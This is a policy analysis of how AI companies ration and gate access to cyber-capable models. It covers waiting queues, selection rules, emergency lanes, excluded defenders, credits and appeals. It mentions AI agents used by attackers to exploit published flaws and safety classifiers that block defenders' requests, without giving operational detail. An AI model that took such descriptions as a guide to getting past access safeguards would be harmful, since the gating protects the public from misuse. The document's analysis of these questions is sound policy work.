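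## How should programs handle limited places and long queues?

Hiring more reviewers shortens a queue of unread applications, but it doesn't add places to a program that is deliberately kept small. Such a program needs a rule for choosing among qualified applicants. Anthropic has had both problems since April 2026. Its experience with Project Glasswing suggests that places should go to organisations that can fix the flaws a model finds, not only to those with the most to lose.

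### Four causes of scarcity

Access can run short for four reasons:

- Computing capacity: the provider has too few chips to serve everyone it would approve.
- Reviewers' time: applications arrive faster than staff can judge them.
- Deliberate limits on exposure: the provider keeps numbers low because every extra user could misuse the model or lose control of an account.
- Government limits: officials restrict who may have access, as the US government did in June when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

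Outsiders can find it hard to tell which one applies. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic couldn't serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for government users such as the National Security Agency. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later it announced 150 new members, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed,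 without explaining what had changed.

How a company should handle a queue depends on why places are limited. A company short of chips could admit more people by giving each approved user a smaller allowance, but that wouldn't help if the company wanted fewer people to have the model. Sending better evidence won't help an applicant whom a government has excluded. Companies should therefore tell people on a waiting list which limit applies to them.

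### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic launched the project with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source code as well as their own.

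Members didn't have to pay much at first, because Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the trial period, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

The 150 members added in June were based in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

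Selecting applicants by the number of people at risk makes good use of a place when one organisation's code runs on millions of machines. But this number can overstate how many people the model would help to protect. A large software company's many security specialists might find flaws without the model that a water utility's only specialist might miss. Anthropic's announcement gave no estimates for individual members, so a rejected organisation could not compare itself with those that got in.

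Anthropic also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 members in June were about 0.1% of that group.

### What the members found

By late May, Anthropic and its first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

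Anthropic later raised the total to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had surveyed only some partners for that figure, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until it is fixed. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticised the lack of fixes and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw had not yet passed.

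Repairs still lagged behind findings in November. The public ledger of Anthropic's open-source findings listed 37,966 items, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes over the previous two months. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic. The ledger also leaves out the partners' own code, so it can't be used to check the figure of 129,000.

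Giving a place to an organisation that can't keep up with repairs may produce little more than a list of weaknesses that somebody could steal. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Companies that scan their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, the product's customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

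Programs can provide help along with access. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) launched one program that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure and another that offers open-source projects free regular scans. The scans can still create work for volunteers. By November the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and were still assessing nine.

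### Six ways to ration places

Doctors have long had to ration kidneys, ventilators and vaccines. In a 2009 paper in *The Lancet*, the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed the main principles for rationing and concluded that none was sufficient on its own. The same is probably true of AI access. But an applicant's usefulness to others should count for more in AI access than in a hospital, because a defender's access protects other people, while a transplant mostly benefits the patient.

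First come, first served takes little work to run and leaves little room for favouritism. It works well when waits are short and applicants' needs are similar. Otherwise it favours people who hear about a program early and have staff to fill in the forms. American kidney patients used to gain priority from the day they joined the waiting list, which favoured those whose doctors referred them promptly. Since 2014, patients who started dialysis before joining the list have also received credit for that time. An access program can't easily give defenders credit from the date their need began, but it could collect applications for two weeks and treat them as if they had all arrived together.

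Invitation suits the first weeks of a dangerous model, when a company wants a few partners whom it can vet closely. But the company may choose organisations it already knows, or judge candidates by irrelevant standards. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee considered patients' income, marital status and church involvement when choosing who would get scarce places on dialysis machines. Invitation can also raise concerns about favouritism. Amazon, Google and Broadcom were launch partners in Project Glasswing and also had deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. All three are important enough to global computing that their selection isn't evidence of favouritism, but detailed criteria would have made it easier to rule out.

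Charging for use discourages members from using computing power they don't need. But price is a poor way to choose members, because it reflects what defenders can afford rather than how many people they protect. At Project Glasswing's prices, a scan that sends the model 100 million tokens and receives 10 million would cost $3,750. A bank could easily pay that, but a volunteer might be unable to. Credits reduce this problem, and in August Anthropic announced another $35 million of them for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

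Ranking applicants by expected protective benefit is the best rule if the estimates are good. A reviewer would estimate how many people depend on the applicant's systems, how many more flaws the applicant would find with the model, and whether it could repair them. Suppose a large software company serves 100 million people and the model would expose an extra 5% of its serious flaws, while a maker of hospital equipment serves 10 million and the model would expose an extra 60%. If both could repair everything they found, the smaller company would make slightly better use of the place, because 60% of 10 million is more than 5% of 100 million. In practice these percentages would be guesses, and applicants would have reason to exaggerate them.

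A lottery is fairest among qualified applicants who are expected to do about the same amount of good, because reviewers then don't have to invent differences between them. In 2020, hospitals in Pittsburgh held a lottery for remdesivir, a scarce Covid-19 drug, and gave essential workers and people from poorer districts better odds. A lottery wastes places when some applicants would do far more good than others. Programs also need to check identities before the draw so that one person can't enter under several names.

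Reserved places protect groups that would lose under the other rules. Some American states set aside part of their Covid-19 vaccine supply for hard-hit communities, and an access program could do the same for hospitals or volunteer maintainers. But reserved places may go unused, or go to weaker applicants than the ones turned away. How much a reserve helps a group also depends on how the company counts places. Suppose a program reserves 20 of its 100 places for hospitals, and 15 hospitals would have won places in open competition. The reserve adds only five hospitals if the company counts those 15 towards the 20, but it can add up to 20 if the company fills the reserved places separately.

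These rules work better together. After checking that applicants are safe to admit, a company could give places to the few whose work protects far more people than anyone else's, fill the reserved places, and hold a lottery among the remaining applicants. It could then use price to help divide computing time among the members.

### Anthropic's user caps and review targets

Anthropic's cyber program limits the number of people in each approved organisation as well as choosing the organisations. In early December 2026, Anthropic gave these caps and targets:

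| Application | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | 75 | Two weeks, but high demand was making reviews take longer |
| Specialized Access | 25 | None |
| Service or product for clients | Not stated | About one week |

In July, when the program had a single level of access, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within two business days.

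The caps reduce the risk within each organisation, but total exposure still grows as the program admits more organisations. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, 5,000 people could reach the model with the fewest safeguards.

An organisation using Claude Console can also exceed its cap by accident, because every administrator counts as a user. All its workspaces then lose their special access until the number of users falls back within the cap. A firm at a cap of 25 users could stop its own work by appointing one more administrator. Blocking only the newest user would limit exposure equally well.

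Access can come later than the target even when the decision is on time. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for the Mythos models.

### The arithmetic of delay

Small increases in demand can cause long delays. Suppose applications arrive at random times, reviews vary randomly in length, and the reviewers work through them in order. The average time from application to decision is then:

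average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in applications per week, and the answer is in weeks. With a capacity of 50 a week, the results are:

| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.7 days |
| 45 | 90% | 1.4 days |
| 49 | 98% | 7 days |
| 60 | 120% | Keeps rising, as the backlog grows by 10 a week |

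A 9% increase in applications, from 45 to 49, makes the average wait five times as long. This happens because reviewers can't save unused time from a quiet day for a busy one. When they have almost no spare time, one busy day leaves a backlog that lasts for weeks.

At 60 applications a week, 100 people are waiting after ten weeks, and a new applicant can expect a decision in about two weeks. If arrivals then fell back to 45 a week, the reviewers would need 20 weeks to clear the backlog. The formula treats the team as one fast reviewer, so it somewhat understates the time to a decision when several people each handle their own cases. Waits still rise steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

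Reapplications make waits longer. If reviewers refuse a tenth of 45 new applicants each week and each refused applicant reapplies once, the weekly total rises to 49.5 applications and the average time to a decision rises from 1.4 days to two weeks. Anthropic doesn't let applicants edit a submitted application, so one with a broken link may take two reviews when a quick correction would have been enough.

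A company should leave perhaps a fifth of its reviewers' time free and bring in more reviewers before a launch that will attract applicants. Anthropic hasn't said how far beyond two weeks its Red Team reviews are running, so testers waiting for a decision can't tell whether to expect three weeks or three months.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

The harm from waiting depends partly on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. In the third quarter of 2026, they took three days on average to exploit high-severity flaws, and 71% of the exploitation began within a week, according to data from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

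Other measurements give very different numbers:

- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws newly identified as exploited in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, but the median was 80 days afterwards.
- Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, put the average for 2025 at seven days before a patch existed, based on investigations by the security company Mandiant.

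Rapid7 tracked only 43 flaws, all of high or critical severity, while Garrity's larger set included many that attackers first used months after publication. Mandiant's average can fall below zero because attackers used some flaws before the software's maker released a patch.

By Rapid7's figures, an analyst who applied for Defense Access on the day a flaw became public would get an answer about a day before the average attack began. An analyst who waited two weeks would usually be too late. US government guidance now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, and a two-day review would use up most of that time.

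Attackers may not have to wait for approval. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker who used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack printer management software in August. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws published four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations, half of them schools. Attackers may not even need a flaw to be published. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents had found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before a patch was public.

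Faster access doesn't help every defender, though. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A company that slow would gain little by getting a model two weeks sooner. Most flaws also never come under attack, and VulnCheck knew of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Programs should put people responding to an attack in a separate queue from those planning routine scans, who can usually wait.

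### Access during the review

Interim access gives an applicant a limited tier while a fuller review continues. Anthropic already does this for people who apply for Red Team or Specialized Access and qualify for a lower tier. This adds almost no risk, because Anthropic would have approved them for the lower tier anyway.

How much interim access helps depends on the work. The Hacker News reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The four penetration testers from the earlier example could use their interim access to check whether a reported flaw was real, but they probably still couldn't do most of the work they had applied for. A hospital analyst studying malware would lose much less by starting with Defense Access.

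A company could go further and grant a basic tier as soon as an applicant passes the identity check, before anyone has judged the work. That would be riskier, since an identity check reveals little about intent. It makes sense only for a tier that could do only limited harm if misused, and the access should expire if the review doesn't confirm it within, say, 30 days.

### An emergency lane

In its published instructions, Anthropic gives no emergency route and tells applicants whose reviews run late that they don't need to contact support. If ransomware spread through a hospital's network on a Friday night, even an answer within the two-day target might come after the hospital had begun turning patients away.

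An emergency lane could give the hospital access within an hour, limited to malware analysis and repair. Access would end after 72 hours unless a reviewer extended it. Someone other than the applicant, such as the national cyber response agency, should confirm the incident. Reviewers should also phone the hospital on a number they found themselves, because an intruder who controls its email could send a convincing request. Staff could watch these few accounts closely and examine all their activity afterwards.

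The emergency lane will fail if everyone uses it. A company could require applicants to name the incident they are responding to, and bar organisations that exaggerate from using the lane again. Reviewers should handle ordinary cases until an emergency arrives, then deal with the emergency first, because keeping reviewers idle in reserve would lengthen the ordinary queue. If a company can do 50 reviews a week and receives 45 ordinary applications, setting aside 4 reviews for emergencies would leave 46 and raise the average wait from 1.4 days to a week.

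Preparing before an emergency would save more time than a fast review. A hospital could pass the identity and security checks in advance and keep its access turned off until needed. It could also hire an incident-response firm that is already approved for client work. Either option would avoid the setup delay that cloud customers face, which an emergency decision alone would not prevent.

### What should happen when a deadline passes?

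Anthropic faces no consequence if it misses its targets. A binding deadline needs a default outcome for when reviewers miss it, and automatic approval is the one applicants would like most. In the earlier example, 0.2% of applicants intended misuse. Approving everyone without review would do more good than harm only if a misuser did less than 499 times as much harm as an honest user did good. If attackers learned to apply when reviewers were busy, and the share of misusers among late cases rose to 2%, the limit would fall to 49 times. Automatic approval might suit a tier only slightly more permissive than the public model, but it would be reckless for Red Team Access or advanced biology.

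Automatic refusal is safer for the company, but it means applicants are refused because the company has too few staff. It could also hide the delays, since an overdue case would disappear from the backlog and return a week later as a new application.

A better default is to send the overdue case to a senior manager, tell the applicant the new decision date, and extend any interim access until then. The manager should have the authority to reassign or hire staff. If overdue cases keep reaching someone with that authority, the company has a reason to fix the queue.

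## Which defenders are left out, and what could reach them?

Access programs turn away many defenders before anyone judges their work, because these defenders don't have an employer, live in a region the programs don't serve or can't meet the rules on accounts and data. In 2026 even the main cyber agency of the United States waited about two months for Anthropic's Mythos models, and the European Union's waited about five. Products that return a finished patch could reach more defenders than easier application forms would, but such products offer little to someone who needs to ask a model about new malware.

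### Two government agencies that had to wait

CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, had no access to Claude Mythos Preview two weeks after Anthropic announced it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but neither Anthropic nor CISA would comment on CISA's lack of access.

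CISA's own staff shortages may have contributed. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left the year before. A better application process helps less if an agency has no staff free to pursue access.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around June 10 but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By early July it was using Mythos to audit government software, three people told Reuters (Satter, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

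The delay mattered partly because security teams at power plants and banks look to CISA for information about threats and for help deciding what to fix first. Some of these industries already had access to the model, since members of Project Glasswing were using it to scan their own networks. But an agency that hasn't tried a model has to rely on other people's descriptions when it gives advice.

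ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longer:

- May 29: Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco and then invited it to arrange access for ENISA.
- June 1: Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.
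- June 12: The US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- September 10: The Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported.

Reports disagree about what ENISA lost in June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, wrote that the US order cut the agency off, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept Mythos Preview. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* also said ENISA lost access. But Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* said ENISA was invited and then denied access. All three relied on the same Bloomberg report. The Outlook Business version fits better with the ENISA official's statement in early June, so the agency probably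 lost a promised place rather than a working account.

Even in September, ENISA got an older model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given it GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also provided GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). A defender excluded by one company may therefore still get a strong model from another, although GPT-5.6-Cyber came out only in August and could not have helped in June.

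### Barriers in the rules

Most excluded defenders don't have a government to negotiate for them. The table lists the main barriers they face under the programs' rules as of autumn 2026, and who could remove each one.

| Barrier | Example | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | An independent researcher can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and OpenAI has made only a few exceptions for Red | The AI company |
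| Location | OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region | The AI company, or a government that restricts it |
| Age or identity papers | OpenAI rejects a 17-year-old who finds bugs; Anthropic requires a government photo ID from individuals | The AI company, by accepting other evidence |
| Hardware key | OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone, or two models of key made by TrustKey | The applicant, by buying another key |
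| Managed account | An employee can't turn on OpenAI's required security setting in an account the employer manages | The employer, by applying as an organisation |
| Platform | Individual customers of the coding tool Cursor can't join Anthropic's program through it | The platform, or the applicant by switching |
| Cost | A volunteer can't afford repeated scans or a paid plan | The AI company or a donor |
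| Data storage | A hospital's rules forbid the provider to keep its prompts | The AI company, by letting customers hold the data |

Applicants can remove few of these barriers themselves. The rule against individuals is the most serious barrier for skilled people because it blocks whole categories of work. A lone researcher who finds a flaw in a popular router, for example, may need a working exploit to persuade the manufacturer that the flaw is real. The companies have a reason to prefer organisations, which can supervise their staff and remain responsible after one person leaves. But the same researcher could register a company, earn a recent CVE credit in its name and meet Anthropic's published condition for an established testing firm, while still having no colleague to supervise the work.

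OpenAI's account rules can make both of its application routes hard to use for some people. Individual applicants must turn on Advanced Account Security, but OpenAI doesn't offer this setting for enterprise-managed accounts. A hospital analyst with such an account has to either persuade the hospital to apply or open a personal account and risk breaking the hospital's rules by using it for work. The hardware-key rule still applies to an individual Blue user who joins a small company's Business workspace.

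The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user who did defensive work with Claude asked how to apply and was told that the option existed for Enterprise teams but not for individual plans. That user could subscribe to Claude directly, but that would mean paying for a second subscription and changing tools.

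Location is harder to work around. After the June restrictions ended, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back for the general public but kept Mythos 5 for approved US organisations, according to Techzine. JPMorgan Chase, one of Glasswing's launch partners, itself cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, heise online reported. A hospital abroad may run the same equipment as an American one and face the same criminals, so a rule based on location can exclude organisations that need protection just as much.

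Some defenders also remain blocked after approval. OpenAI warns that its systems may still stop an approved user's request, slow it down or send it to another model. Setup mistakes can block requests too, because an organisation's default API project can't use Daybreak, and GPT-6.1 Terra applies its standard safeguards to any request that leaves out the Daybreak setting. A team without an experienced administrator could conclude that approval had changed nothing. OpenAI could prevent this by stating in each refusal whether Daybreak was on for that request.

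### Does exclusion help attackers?

Excluding a defender helps attackers if the attackers have a capable tool of their own, the defender would have used the model to find and fix a flaw, and nobody else would have fixed it. The first condition already holds for many attacks. In October 2026 the European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack that exposed the names and email addresses of users of its EU Academy website, according to *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026). The AI tool was available to the public, according to a statement quoted in the Greek report *Η Κομισιόν επιβεβαίωσε ότι έπεσε «θύμα» κυβερνοεπίθεσης με τη χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (iefimerida, 2026).

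ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 by the time of the attack, and a different body, CERT-EU, handles incidents for the EU's own institutions. The attack therefore doesn't show that exclusion helped the attackers. Giving one agency access to a model protects other organisations only if the agency scans their systems or passes on what it learns.

No company can take an open-weight model away from attackers. The attacker who broke into printer-management software in August used an open-weight model to exploit two published flaws. The campaign shows that an attacker doesn't need the strongest model when victims are slow to install patches. It isn't evidence that open-weight models have caught up with Mythos, because exploiting a published flaw is usually easier than finding an unknown one.

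A late start hurts defenders more when open-weight models catch up with a gated model quickly. Suppose they catch up nine months after its launch. A defender who gets access after three months then has six months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equal tool. If they catch up after four months, the same defender has only one month. The median patching time is 87 days, so many organisations would not finish in time. The nine-month and four-month figures are invented, because an open-weight model may trail by different amounts in finding flaws, exploiting them and running a long attack.

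Defenders who already had access lost some of this time to the June order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said the order would cut short an early window for cybersecurity experiments, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Patches from larger companies make exclusion less harmful. Suppose a hospital has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 80 of them in commercial products and 20 in software its own staff wrote. The product makers have a strong model and repair 60 of the 80. The hospital installs 45 of those repairs, which leaves 55 flaws:

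- 20 in the hospital's own software, which direct access to a model could help it find and fix.
- 15 in products whose patches it hasn't installed, where it needs staff time more than a model.
- 20 that the product makers haven't repaired. A model might help the hospital to limit the danger, but only the makers can properly fix them.

The makers' access protects the hospital more than its own would, as long as it installs the patches. But attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what the maker fixed. As AI speeds up that comparison, an organisation that is slow to install patches may be in more danger after a patch is released than before.

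The argument that excluding defenders helps attackers is strongest for a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software. That person cannot rely on a larger company to supply the patch, so excluding them could leave a flaw in thousands of products. The argument is weakest for a small business that uses ordinary commercial software and installs updates automatically.

### Products that return a patch

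In an output-only product such as Claude Security, an administrator turns on the service and a user chooses the code to scan. Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws, each with its type, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person must review and approve every patch. The user can't ask Mythos anything else. If they repair the code interactively, they use whichever models their organisation can already use.

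This approach could remove several barriers. Users don't have to pass a review for direct access to Mythos, and Anthropic mentioned no country limits when it added Mythos 5 to the service in August. But it limited the service to Enterprise customers, which excludes most volunteers and many small organisations. Offering the same scans to smaller customers would probably reach more defenders than adding another access tier.

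The main safety concern is that attackers could also use a list of flaws. Anthropic says the service is for code the customer owns, but a criminal could copy an open-source project and present it as their own. This risk was a stronger reason for caution in August than it is now, because since September the public has been able to use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities.

A hospital that buys all its software usually has no source code to scan, so a source code scan doesn't help it. Anthropic also plans to build Mythos 5 into the security products and services that defenders already use, which could help such a hospital. For example, the hospital's monitoring company might use the model to sort alerts and send the hospital only the urgent ones. The monitoring company would then need the approval, security controls and data storage agreement, while the hospital kept its existing contract.

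Output-only products work less well when the defender doesn't know in advance what to ask for. A product could return a standard report on any malware sample, but an analyst's next question often depends on the previous answer. Analysts like the one who wrote AppSec Santa still need direct access.

### Credits and grants

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers secure open-source software. Recipients can use the credits to patch live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few larger pilot grants, so an individual maintainer would benefit mainly through an organisation that wins one.

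At Project Glasswing's prices, the $35 million fund would pay for about 9,300 scans like the $3,750 one in the earlier example. But Anthropic's ledger of open-source findings already shows far more flaws than repairs, so more scanning could just add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

Credits can pay for a model to draft and test a patch, but not for a maintainer to check it. If Anthropic gave a tenth of the fund in cash, it would cover 35,000 hours of maintainers' work at $100 an hour. If each repair took ten hours to check and release, they could complete 3,500, about 16 times the 217 on the ledger in November. Both the wage and the time per repair are assumptions, but even at 50 hours each, the money would cover 700 repairs. Anthropic has already given open-source security groups some cash through Project Glasswing.

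OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised access. Applicants explain what they protect and how credits would help them find, prioritise and fix flaws. OpenAI doesn't state how much it will provide, and warns that applying doesn't guarantee funding, access to a model or an answer by a set date.

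An organisation could therefore get credits for a model it isn't allowed to use, or approval for a model it can't afford. OpenAI could avoid this by deciding both requests together. It could also include hardware keys with its grants to maintainers, since a key costs little compared with the work it would make possible.

### Filters that need fewer exceptions

Better classifiers could make many applications unnecessary, including those of AppSec Santa's author and Helton. Their accounts give no rate of false blocks and leave out anyone who saw the notice and gave up. Helton's notice also suggested switching to an older Claude model, which might be enough for an easy question but is a poor substitute on a difficult one.

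Anthropic's September figure of around 60% fewer interventions is encouraging, but it describes an average Claude Code session. With the same reduction, a security specialist who used to run into ten blocks a week would still run into four. The reduction could be much smaller for specialists, because their honest requests look more like attacks than an ordinary programmer's do. A company could measure this by asking experienced defenders to label a sample of blocked requests from security work, with the customers' permission, and then publishing the share that should have gone through.

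A company can also reduce blocks by opening a task to everyone, as Anthropic did with finding vulnerabilities. This reaches defenders an application form can't help, including volunteers who don't want to show a passport and people who have never heard of the program. It suits tasks that help attackers relatively little, such as repairing code or explaining how to detect known malware, but it would be a mistake for building a complete attack on a power grid.

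The list of open tasks should grow as other models improve, because blocking a task then prevents less harm. Every three months, companies could test the best open-weight models on the restricted tasks, and open any task where the restriction no longer gives defenders an advantage. They should be slower to open tasks in biology, where a mistake could be much harder to reverse.

### Sponsorship by a trusted body

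A sponsor could vouch for defenders who can't prove their legitimacy on their own. For example, an open-source foundation might know that a volunteer with no company or security certificate has maintained a network library for eight years. The foundation would confirm the person's identity and work, hold the account, provide a hardware key and report any suspected misuse. The AI company would review the foundation in detail and each volunteer more briefly.

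This could make approvals safer as well as easier. In the earlier example, when the number of misusers who applied fell tenfold, about ten times as much harm per misuser became acceptable. A sponsor that knew its members well might achieve a similar reduction, but one that accepted anyone who paid a membership fee wouldn't reduce the number and might give a misuser a convincing reference.

The company would need to give sponsors a reason to be careful. It could limit each new sponsor to perhaps 20 people, then raise the limit after a year without serious problems. A sponsor that hid misuse should lose the right to vouch for others. But punishing sponsors for every honest mistake would encourage them to choose only well-known people, who need sponsorship least. Each field should also have more than one sponsor, so that a volunteer who has quarrelled with a foundation can go elsewhere.

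Europe may soon have a body that could do part of this work. According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for structured access to advanced models and plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. If national cyber agencies could share the platform, they might save months of negotiation. But if it is used only to assess how dangerous a model is, it won't help a hospital or a water company find flaws in its own systems.

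### Places for maintainers and poorer countries

Reserved places help qualified defenders who would otherwise lose to larger competitors, but only if those defenders are allowed to apply. While Mythos 5 was available only to approved US organisations, a place set aside for Kenya's national response team would have stayed empty. A company has to open access to a defender's region first, and may need a government's agreement.

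In poorer countries, it would often be better to give a reserved place to a national or regional response team than to a single bank or hospital. The team could scan software that many local organisations use and share the repairs with all of them. Besides an account, it would need credits, engineers and secure storage for its findings, because a government agency with a long list of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target. The company should also check that the team would use the model to protect the public, not to spy on people. Spying is a serious concern where the same government buys spyware.

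For open-source software, foundations could hold the reserved places and employ people to check each finding before passing it to a maintainer. Maintainers who wanted direct access could still get it through the foundation. Those who were overwhelmed would receive fewer reports, each with a tested patch. Any place a group didn't use within, say, 60 days could go to the next qualified applicant.

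## How should refusals be explained and appealed?

A company should tell refused applicants which published requirement they failed to meet, and let a second reviewer reconsider the decision in writing. For the most dangerous models, the second review needs better evidence than the first, or it will admit too many people who would misuse them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules for their cyber programs don't describe an appeal against a refusal, although both companies let people appeal when they lose a whole account.

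### What a refused applicant can do now

In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November, it let people submit again if the verification system offered another attempt. Support staff still couldn't reverse a result, grant access or describe the checks behind it, so applicants who weren't offered another attempt had no one to appeal to.

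OpenAI lets some people who lose access reapply. Users whose paid plan or security settings stop qualifying can do so after fixing the problem, and people affected by the Daybreak Blue fault can also reapply. OpenAI may still refuse them.

Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days. It recommends this when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, and suggests checking for simple mistakes, such as having verified as an individual instead of a business. For failed identity checks, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users get several attempts and can then fill in a form to ask staff to look at the problem.

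Anthropic has a separate process for individual blocked requests. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a new member to check first that they were using the approved account and that the work was not prohibited. If the block still looked wrong, the member could submit the details through an escalation form for staff to review.

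Users can report a mistake only if they know about it. Someone who doesn't realise that a weaker model answered may conclude that the model they requested is bad at security work. In June, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

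Both companies already hear appeals about accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* provides an appeal form for banned users, including those banned for repeated policy violations, and lets members of a paused organisation request a review. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its suspension emails. But an honest tester whom Anthropic refuses over a misread document can only apply again.

### Retry, reapplication, appeal and withdrawal

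A refused applicant may need one of several remedies, depending on what went wrong. The table uses the four penetration testers as an example.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Did the check work? | The camera froze while a founder was photographing her passport |
| Reapplication | Does the applicant qualify now? | The firm has earned its first CVE credit since the refusal |
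| Appeal | Was the refusal a mistake? | A reviewer misread a redacted report and thought the firm had attacked a system without permission |
| Review of a withdrawal | Should the firm have lost access it already had? | An automated warning flagged a test that the client had approved |

Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal. If a reviewer misreads a firm's report and the firm sends the same report again, the next reviewer may misread it in the same way. Even if the second reviewer approves the firm, the AI company may never find out that the first one made a mistake.

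### Technical failures that look like refusals

OpenAI tells some applicants, in a single notice, that it could not verify their identity or that their account does not qualify. It uses the same notice for a blurry photo, a software fault and a real refusal, and applicants on OpenAI's community forum have struggled to work out which one applies to them.

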